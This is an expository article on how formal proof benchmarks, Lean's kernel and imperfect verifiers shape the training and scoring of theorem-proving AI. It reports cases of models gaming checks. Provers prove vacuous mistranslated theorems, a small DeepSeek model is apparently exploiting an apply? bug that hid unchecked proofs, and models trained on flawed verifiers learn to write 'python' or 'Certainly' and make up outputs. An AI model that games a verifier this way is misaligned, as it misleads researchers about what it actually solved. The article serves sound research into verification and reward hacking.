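Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the route from a problem to a published score into five steps, of which the kernel guarantees only the fourth: someone poses a problem, someone translates it into Lean, a prover writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and an evaluation program counts the successes.

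### A two-line proof of the wrong theorem

FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, includes a theorem about a sequence *a*(1), *a*(2), … For every positive whole number *n*, the terms *a*(*d*) for all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that *n* divides *a*(*n*). For example, *a*(1) and *a*(2) are both 2, so *a*(4) = 16 − 2 − 2 = 12, which is divisible by 4. Proving this requires an idea, such as noticing that *a*(*n*) counts the strings of *n* zeros and ones that aren't a shorter string repeated, and that rotating such a string produces *n* different ones.

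The Lean version, with its names changed, has a much shorter proof:

```lean
theorem divides (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n)
    (n : ℕ) : n ∣ a n := by
  have h0 := h 0
  simp at h0
```

Natural numbers in Lean include 0, which the translator should have excluded. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for *n* = 0 the sum is 0, while the assumption `h` requires it to be 2⁰ = 1. The first tactic extracts this case, and the second simplifies it to 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though it doesn't address divisibility.

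The repair is also easy to get wrong. If the translator excludes 0 from the assumption but not from the conclusion, the theorem becomes false, because the conclusion then requires 0 to divide *a*(0). Since 0 divides only 0, *a*(0) would have to be 0, and the assumption doesn't guarantee that.

Subtraction causes similar trouble, because subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Another FormalMath problem compares the numbers of the form *a*² + 1 (2, 5, 10, ...) with those of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5 (1, 2, 5, 10, ...), for positive whole *a* and *b*. The first set lies inside the second. In Lean, *b* = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5, so the second set no longer contains 1 or 2. The first set still contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

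### Why training favours the easy mistakes

Statements with contradictory assumptions can supply many of the proofs a prover trains on, whereas false statements supply none. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 translated statements are faithful and hard, with a 1% chance of a proof per attempt, and that the other ten have contradictory assumptions, with an 80% chance. After 16 attempts at each statement, the prover has about 158 proofs of faithful statements and 128 of contradictory ones. If the program trains on all of them, about 45% of its training data comes from the 1% of statements that are contradictory.

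Keeping one proof per statement would cut that share to about 6%. Difficulty filters such as AlphaProof's matchmaker also help, but they measure only how often attempts succeed. A statement that has lost half its content and become moderately hard therefore passes them as a useful training problem.

Provers do exploit such errors in formal statements. An earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, included an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word with a smallest period *N*. The translator wrote that no number below *N* is a period. This wrongly includes 0, which is always a period because every word matches itself after a shift of 0, so the assumptions contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction without doing any combinatorics. Looking for contradictions among the assumptions is a legitimate proof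 technique, and a prover that trains on many statements like this one will learn to try it first.

### Audits of the benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,318 problems in 13 released versions of five benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal certificate that something was wrong. Neither figure is an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another, warnings about possible division by zero are often harmless, and 199 of the certified faults are apparently statements that a single benchmark, ProverBench, declares as axioms. The FormalMath result is easier to interpret, with 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or 2.5%. That is a lower bound, since the checks can't detect a statement that is provable but too weak.

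People find many more errors by reading the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their originals and corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen could not be proved, and another 169 were easier than the original problems, 81 of them drastically.

Oversimplified problems raise scores, while unprovable ones lower them. On the 45 drastically simplified test problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 37 of the original statements but only 27 of the corrected ones. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved eight of the 13 unprovable test problems once they were repaired, but its overall test score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%. Because 13 of the 244 original test problems are unprovable, no prover can legitimately score above 94.7% on that set, so Seed-Prover's 99.6% must come from a corrected version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain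 that papers often don't say which version they used, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

### Ways to test a translation

The only exact tests of a formal statement use the prover itself. If the prover proves the statement's negation, the statement is false, and if it derives a contradiction from the assumptions, the statement is vacuous. These tests raise no false alarms, but a true statement that is weaker than the original can pass both.

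Back-translation covers more ground. One language model turns the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and another judges whether the result matches the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues compared this judge with Lean experts on translations of the miniF2F test problems by two models, Herald and Kimina-Autoformalizer:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the model judge | Accepted by experts |
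|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

With 128 attempts, the judge approves almost everything. The experts read only the first translation that Lean could compile, so their verdicts can't be compared directly with the judge's. If the experts and the judge had assessed the same Herald translations, the judge's false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong translations that it accepts) would be at least 93%. The repeated attempts probably explain much of the gap between the judge and the experts. A judge that wrongly passes one bad translation in 20 will pass at least one of 128 bad ones more than 99% of the time. With a single attempt, the judge was too strict and rejected many translations that the experts approved.

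Asking a model to look for specific faults produces false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems with known errors or corrections and asked about six types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst on statements whose logical structure had changed in translation.

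A third method compares several formal versions of one problem. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *Conjecturing*, use a check called BEq+, which tries to prove a translation equivalent to a trusted one with a fixed set of Lean tactics. It rejects some correct translations that are worded differently. Stronger tactics would not solve this, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent, and a good enough prover could show that even unrelated ones are equivalent by proving each separately. Without a trusted version, translations can only be compared with each other, and two models that both fail to exclude 0 will agree. None of these audits measured how often models agree on the same mistake.

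*Aristotle* describes a check on the proof rather than the statement. When the training data includes a proof in ordinary language, a judge discards formal proofs that don't follow it. This should catch proofs that rely on contradictory assumptions, although the paper gives no error rate for this check.

Researchers still measure other checks against human review, but human reviewers also make mistakes. People wrote miniF2F's statements, and others had already corrected them before Ospanov and colleagues found 300 that needed correcting. Ospanov and colleagues say they prove every theorem in the new version, but the automatic checks report counterexamples to three. A theorem with a valid proof has no counterexample, so either one of these results is wrong or they refer to different releases.

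### Why people translated AlphaProof's olympiad problems

AlphaProof learned from machine translations, but people translated the 2024 olympiad problems by hand. The difference makes sense because a wrong translation matters more in the competition. In a training set of 80 million statements, it wastes some search or teaches the prover a valid proof of an unintended theorem. In the competition, a valid proof of the wrong theorem earns little or nothing. Sivakumar and colleagues take the hand translation as a sign that automating the whole task is still difficult, and they cite a report that experts can need more than eight hours to formalise one olympiad problem.

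Ospanov and colleagues measured how much a prover's score is inflated when no person checks the formal statements. They used Kimina to translate the original miniF2F test problems into Lean and Goedel-Prover-V2 to prove them. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% still counted after experts removed those whose formal statements were drastically simpler than the original problems. On the corrected benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

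When a problem asks for an answer, a proof checker also does not check that the answer is complete. If the problem is to find the roots of *x*² − 4*x* = 0, a system can state and prove that 0 is a root, which is true but leaves out 4. The statement has to give the full set of roots, {0, 4}, so that an incomplete answer such as {0} cannot be proved.

### The other software that has to work

Even when a formal statement is faithful, its proof can be trusted only if the surrounding software works. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect closely, but three other things can let a bad proof through.

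Lean accepts axioms without proof, and its library relies on a few standard ones. If a file adds the target theorem as an axiom, any prover can "solve" the theorem by citing it. The keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, has a similar effect, because later code can use the unproved statement as if it were a theorem. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a proof depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces.

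Compiled evaluation is another risk. The tactic `native_decide` settles a claim by compiling a program, running it and trusting the answer, so the proof depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known compiler bugs have let the tactic prove false statements, and they recommend banning it in evaluations. The same recommendation comes with Comparator, a checking tool from the Lean community that allows only a conservative set of axioms.

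The third is the interface that passes code to Lean and uses Lean's messages to determine whether a proof succeeded. A faulty interface can report success for a theorem that never reached the kernel.

### Proofs that the kernel never saw

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported the surprising result that their small model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. This raised their total from 49 to 62 of 658. The small model often used two library functions for cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets) that the large one didn't use. In a passage headed "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the researchers suggested that this technique let it solve problems about cardinalities.

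They printed two of these proofs in an appendix. One is about an *n* × *n* grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. The theorem says that any block of *a* rows and *b* columns containing only 1s has *ab* ≤ *n*. The proof converts *ab* and *n* into cardinal numbers and back, and proves the inequality between them with the tactic `apply?`. It never uses the orthogonality, without which the claim is false.

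The tactic `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might fit the goal and displays them as suggestions. Like `sorry`, it leaves the goal unproved, and Lean normally issues a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, however, a second error could suppress that warning. Lean assigns types to levels called universes, and cardinal numbers introduce such a level. When the levels didn't match, Lean stopped processing the theorem before sending it to the kernel and reported no error. Ren and colleagues had tested their models on version 4.9.0, one of the affected versions.

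Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs among those Ren and colleagues claimed, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search, identifies the same two PutnamBench proofs as incorrect and suggests that the small model had learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one had not. This is plausible because training rewarded every proof the checker accepted, and the supposed skill involved the functions that trigger the fault, but nobody has confirmed it by repeating the training with a repaired Lean. Baba and colleagues report that a second version of the DeepSeek paper corrected the results. They also reran the tests of another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, to check its score.

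The fault remains wherever researchers still use the old software. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that another proof by the small DeepSeek model compiled, this time with `apply?` hidden as the last resort in a series of tactics. An audit caught this by checking the proof's axioms and confirming that the proof failed to compile without `apply?`.

Programmers have written independent kernels for Lean that recheck finished proof objects. A second kernel guards against a mistake in the first, since two separate programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. It would also have exposed the `apply?` proofs, provided that the evaluation looked up each theorem by name, because there was no proof object to recheck. A proof that uses `native_decide` contains an axiom in place of the computation, and a second kernel can accept or reject that axiom but can't check the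 computation. Rechecking also doesn't detect mistranslated theorems, because a valid proof of the wrong statement passes every kernel.

### What is left to read

If the kernel is sound and the list of axioms is clean, nobody has to read the proof. A reader who wants to know what it shows needs only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter. Any remaining errors are in that text, and a person has to find them. For example, the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the Aristotle system found a trivial proof.

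A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so it is more useful for one important theorem than for a training set. Experts can debate a single statement for days, but nobody will read 80 million. The checker still keeps invalid proofs out of the set, but a rising number of proved statements doesn't guarantee that the prover is solving more of the original problems.

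## How labelling errors build up over rounds, with and without an exact check

Lean's kernel rejects every invalid proof, however hard the theorem is. Most other checkers accept some wrong answers, and how much this harms training depends on how often the model is right.

### The wrong share of accepted answers

Suppose a prover answers a problem correctly with probability *p*. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, so *f* is its false-acceptance rate. Out of many attempts, a share *p* is correct and accepted, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) is wrong and accepted. Among the accepted answers, therefore:

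```
wrong share = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))
```

| Chance of a correct answer | Attempts per correct answer | Wrong share, f = 0 | Wrong share, f = 1% | Wrong share, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 0% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

At a success rate *p* of 0.1%, the prover writes 999 wrong answers for each correct one, and a verifier with a false-acceptance rate *f* of 1% accepts about ten of the wrong ones. To keep the share of wrong answers among those accepted near 1%, *f* has to be about a hundredth of *p*, so *f* must fall tenfold whenever harder problems reduce *p* tenfold. An exact verifier accepts no wrong answers at any difficulty, so harder problems only increase the number of attempts per label.

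In Dong and Ma's long run in Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements succeeded. A checker with a 1% false-acceptance rate would also have accepted about 25,000 wrong proofs, making 99.5% of the new training data wrong.

Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and gives rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program that compares final answers rejected 10.4% of the correct ones and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. On problems that the prover solves one time in ten, about 78% of the answers the language model accepted would be wrong. The rule-based program would need about 12% more attempts to make up for the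 correct answers it rejected.

A test on a sample cannot establish that *f* is zero. If a checker accepts none of 1,000 wrong answers, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would make three quarters of the accepted answers wrong. For the kernel, *f* is zero because of the way it checks proofs, so this doesn't rest on a sample. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, not the translation.

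### What the next round does with the errors

The formula describes a single batch of answers. The effect on later rounds depends on whether the verifier keeps making the same mistakes. In a simplified model, each new network's answers to a problem have the same proportions as the answers the verifier accepted in the previous round. The table starts from a success rate of 0.1% and shows the share of correct answers after each round for three verifiers.

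| Round | Exact verifier | Accepts a random 1% of wrong answers | Always accepts one kind of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.9% | 9% |

If the mistakes are random, a correct answer is 100 times as likely to pass as a wrong one in every round, so correct answers soon make up nearly all of the network's output, even though 91% of the labels in the first round are wrong. In the last column, one kind of wrong answer always passes. It makes up 1% of the wrong answers at the start, so the false-acceptance rate is also 1%. After one round, the network produces only correct answers and wrong answers of this kind. The verifier accepts all of them, so its false-acceptance rate is now 100%, and the proportion of wrong answers stays the same in later rounds.

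Random mistakes also persist if a program stores every accepted proof and never checks it again. Suppose a statement has no proof, the prover makes 16 attempts at it per round, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of them. The chance that the program has recorded a proof is 15% after one round, 55% after five and 80% after ten. On a set of such statements, the number marked as solved would keep rising. With an exact verifier, it would stay at zero, and the researchers could see that the curriculum had stalled.

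### Training runs with deliberate noise

Several groups have recently added errors to a verifier on purpose. Most of these experiments used GRPO or a similar method instead of expert iteration. These methods learn from rejected answers as well as accepted ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO mathematically, assuming that the verifier's errors are random. The outcome depends on *J*, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *J* is positive, training eventually eliminates the wrong answers. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, the wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves *J* positive changes the speed of learning but not the end point.

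Their equation also relates learning speed to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When *p* and *f* are both small, the speed relative to training with a perfect verifier is roughly the square root of the share that are correct. With *f* at 1%, learning runs at about 71% of full speed when *p* is 1%, and at about 30% when *p* is 0.1%. In the second case, 91% of the accepted answers are wrong, which slows learning by a factor of about three but does not reverse it.

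Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. The type of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that at *J* = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise. This fits the formula, since only false acceptances reward wrong answers.

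Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi also report, reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. Their model started with 4.82% correct answers on MATH-500. If its success rate on the training questions was similar, about 93% of the answers rewarded at the start were wrong. It still reached 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With half of the verdicts reversed, which makes *J* zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, collapsed with 30% reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The theory therefore predicts the direction of learning better than how much performance a run of limited length will lose.

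Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the exact answer. They then altered the verifier in different ways:

| Change to the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or false rejections | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final result |
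| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, because the model first has to drop the format |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

When the verifier accepted close answers, its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, much as in the last column of the three-verifier table. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. The two keywords led to different results because a model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum, whereas the model that learned to mention Python wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. It gave −33.054 for the sum above, where the correct answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report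 that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with an exact verifier.

The false-acceptance rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even when the initial rate was very low. They also found that accepting errors on both sides of the correct answer only kept accuracy low, while accepting them on one side could make it collapse, even at a lower error rate. Using the exact verifier part of the time helped, but Gupta and Joshi reported that preventing a collapse required an exact check at every second step.

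Wrong verdicts from ordinary, incomplete tests can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on programming problems whose test suites let some wrong programs through. The share of reward that went to these programs did not grow during training, and in one of three sets of runs it shrank slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Still, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand.

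If the error rates are known, a program can correct the rewards on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* by subtracting the false-acceptance rate from each reward and dividing the result by *J* (one minus the two error rates). With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction doesn't identify the wrong labels, and it becomes very noisy when *J* is small. It also assumes that errors are random. A related correction failed when wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

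In all these experiments the noise affected training. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) instead varied a filter on finished programs so that it rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the formula gives a correct share of 10% without a filter and 31% with the 75% filter. The formula does not include the number of attempts, which fits their finding that extra attempts helped mainly when the filter was strong.

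### Values have no verifier

No verifier checks a value network's estimates of unfinished positions. In theorem proving, a bad estimate only leads to extra attempts, because the kernel still checks every proof that becomes a policy label. In games, errors in the estimates also distort the visit counts that serve as policy labels. Kong and colleagues note that such errors affect the targets for later self-play games. In their Connect Four runs, the value loss spiked repeatedly throughout training, and they suggest that this happened because the network's training targets shifted as its own games changed.

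Anthony and colleagues describe expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration that uses a search to look several steps ahead instead of one. For the one-step version, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis published a classical bound in 1996. After many rounds, the policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

```
limiting loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²
```

Here ε is the largest error in the current policy's estimated value at any position, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The loss is measured at the position where the policy does worst.

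The bound comes from three steps:

1. The policy chooses between moves by comparing their estimated values. If one estimate is too high by ε and another too low by ε, the choice can cost 2ε. The values lie one step ahead, so the cost is 2γε.
2. The policy can make such a mistake at every later step. With discounting, these costs add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ).
3. Each round shrinks the remaining gap to the best policy by at least the factor γ, but can add the cost from step 2. The gap can therefore settle at 2γε/(1 − γ)².

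With discount factor γ = 0.9 and value errors of up to ε = 0.01, each round removes a tenth of the policy's gap to optimal play and can add 0.18, so the bound on the gap approaches 1.8. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 198. That bound is uninformative in a game where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, because no policy can fall short of optimal play by more than 2. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 with γ = 0.99, the value estimates would have to be accurate to about five millionths in every position.

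The bound is very loose in practice because it assumes that the largest error occurs at every decision and always favours the worse move. In ordinary training, many errors cancel or are too small to change which move looks best. Some specially constructed problems reach the bound, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

The bound doesn't apply directly to Go, chess or Hex, because these games have no discount (γ = 1) and the formula would divide by zero. The errors are still limited, since every game ends with a result between −1 and +1. The bound also assumes one decision-maker in a fixed environment, whereas in self-play the opponent changes too.

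In games like chess, every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, with a value of +1, 0 or −1. If a network's estimates were always less than 0.5 away from these values, it would rank every winning move above every drawing one and every drawing move above every losing one, so choosing the move with the highest estimate would give perfect play. This is hard to achieve for every position because networks are less accurate on positions that rarely come up in their games.

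### Correct labels on too few problems

The formula measures whether accepted labels are correct, but neither it nor an exact verifier shows whether those labels cover the problems that matter. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a problem on which the model never produces a correct answer stays at zero however good the verifier is. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing among a model's answers. How far a method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the verifier's error rates and the range of answers the model produces.

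Yoshiyama and colleagues trained without a verifier for the target problem. Their system trains one copy of a language model to write practice problems related to the target and another copy to solve them. The expected outputs come from running the first copy's program, so each practice problem has a mechanical check. Without any filter on the final answers, this raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points on a set of hard problems. But on problems the original model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, the gain was close to zero at every filter strength. The practice problems could make a rare solution more frequent, but they rarely led the model to solutions it almost never found.

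Coverage can also fail when every label is correct. The Connect Four networks that Neumann and Gros tested were less accurate on positions that rarely came up in self-play, although the rules scored every training game correctly. In theorem proving, Chen and Li show that the number of proved theorems can grow quickly without the theorems becoming more diverse.

Suppose a problem set contains 1,000 inequalities that the prover solves half the time and 1,000 combinatorics problems that it solves once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts at each problem and an exact verifier, the prover solves practically all the inequalities and about two of the combinatorics problems. Every label is correct, but nearly all the training data is about inequalities. A verifier that accepted 1% of wrong proofs would also accept wrong proofs for about 150 of the combinatorics problems. The prover would then seem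 better at combinatorics than it is, and the researchers would have less reason to look for the easier combinatorics problems it needs.

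## Using the method where outcomes cannot be checked exactly

Few fields have an exact verifier like Lean's kernel. In many others, a program can still check part of the outcome, and how much it can check limits how far developers can trust the training loop's labels.

| Field | What a program can settle | Nearest form of expert iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Proof search, then training on accepted proofs |
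| Mathematics with numerical answers | Whether the answer is right, but not the reasoning | Many attempts, then training on those with the right answer |
| Programming | Whether the program works on the tested inputs | Many attempts, then training on those that pass |
| Proofs in prose, essays, research plans | Nothing, so a person or a model gives an opinion | Training on a grader's scores |

### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

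Language models usually solve a problem better if they write out some reasoning before the answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on reasoning it had written itself. The model attempted every question in a training set, a program discarded the attempts with wrong answers, and the researchers trained the original model on the rest. The new model then attempted all the questions again. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration, but their "expert" is an answer key, which does not improve between rounds.

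Like a theorem prover, the model stops improving once it stops solving new questions. To restart progress, the researchers gave the model the correct answer to each question it had got wrong, as a hint, and asked for reasoning that led there. They removed the hint before training. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. Without hints, the model did badly on each length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

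The table gives results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, a few worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Own reasoning, no hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Own reasoning, with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

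GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training to answer directly.

The answer key checks only the answer, but the model also trains on the reasoning. If a model knows the answer to 40% of five-option questions and guesses the rest, 23% of the reasoning that passes the filter reached the correct answer by guessing. With two options, the share is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues also found examples of circular reasoning, in which the answer must have a certain property and the chosen option has it, with no explanation of why it does.

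They also tried to collect more training data by making the model's attempts more random. More attempts then reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless. A theorem prover can make as many random attempts as its developers can pay for without this problem, because Lean checks every step.

### Sampling in place of tree search

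*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, a model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH set, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from the APPS coding set. An automatic checker compared the answers with the key or ran the code on test cases, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. The original model then trained on these solutions.

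Singh and colleagues describe the difference from expert iteration as sampling instead of tree search. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing solution y, and r(y) is 1 when the check passes and 0 otherwise, the model trains towards

```
q(y) = p(y) · r(y) / (sum of p · r over all solutions)
```

Sampling whole solutions gives a large improvement on any problem that the model sometimes solves, but it can only reweight solutions that the model already writes. Problems that the model almost never solves add little to the training data. Unlike this sampling, a Go search looks at the positions that follow a move, so it can promote a move that the network ranked low.

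Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by about six points. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. Retraining between rounds therefore seems to help beyond the effect of extra data, although the gap is small and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. In the second, results on new problems got worse while results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small problem set. Weak tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A program that returns the first number passes both tests. Training on that program would raise the score on the training problems but teach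 the model a wrong method.

Most developers have since moved to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which update the model continually instead of collecting a dataset first. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor to near-perfect results on competitions such as AIME within a year. Models trained this way still judge proofs badly and often accept arguments with obvious flaws. Many problems also have no final answer to reward because the task is to prove something.

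### Borrowing verdicts from board games

Games provide exact results in unlimited numbers, so researchers have tried to use them to teach language models general reasoning. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained programs related to MuZero on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. At each saved position, the trained program ran 50 simulations and recorded its move, the alternatives and the lines of play that followed. Another program replayed these lines under the rules of the game, discarded any record it could not reproduce, and turned the rest into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative.

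The rules guarantee that every move in these texts is legal and every reported win is real, but the recommended move is only the search's estimate of the best move after 50 simulations.

The language models were trained on about 15,600 such examples, a fifth of which were questions about the board, such as which moves are legal. In the more successful of two training methods, the model writes an answer, and a frozen copy that can also see the search record gives probabilities for each next word. The model is then trained towards those probabilities. The language model never searches, and the game programs learn nothing from it, so the method corresponds to one round of expert iteration with a fixed expert.

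As a control, Molfetta and colleagues ran the same training on moves from a simple rule-based player that does not search. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Language model | Before training | Rule-based player | Search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
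| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Only the weakest Qwen model gained much, and 9.8 of the 12.5 points it gained came from learning from the rule-based player. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the gain may come from practice at giving one answer in a fixed format. Search mattered more in 15 unfamiliar board games, where the same model won 15% of its games before training, 35% after learning from the rule-based player and 45% after learning from search. Replacing the four games with 50 sets of rules raised the mathematics average further to 39.2. The results show some transfer from games to mathematics in a small model, and hardly any in models that already reason well.

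### Training a model to grade proofs

A reader has to judge whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct. DeepSeek's developers collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The developers then used these scores to train a grading model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of one minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

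Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the error it describes does not exist. The developers therefore had experts rate the grader's written analyses, trained a second model on those ratings, and multiplied the reward by the second model's rating. The second model's average rating of analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grader's scores. Because the second model was also part of the reward, this increase is not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

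The proof writer then trained against the grader. It had to assess its own proof too, and its reward was

```
0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · accuracy of self-assessment · quality of self-assessment
```

Suppose the quality rating is always 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer scores it 0 and nothing if the writer claims it is correct. A proof with a minor gap earns 0.62 if the writer assesses it honestly and 0.50 if the writer claims it is perfect. The formula rewards a writer for finding its own mistakes, and rewards it more for fixing them before finishing.

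To keep the grader ahead of a stronger writer, the developers spent more computation on grading. Several independent analyses looked for errors in each new proof, and the second model checked whether the errors were real. A proof with no confirmed error received the label 1, and a proof with enough confirmed errors received the lowest score that any analysis had given. The developers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced all human labels, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that quality checks found its labels well aligned with expert judgement.

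How well repeated grading works depends on why the grader misses an error. If a single analysis notices a flaw 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will notice it about 96% of the time. But if the grader has never learned to recognise that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the flawed proof will be used for training with full marks.

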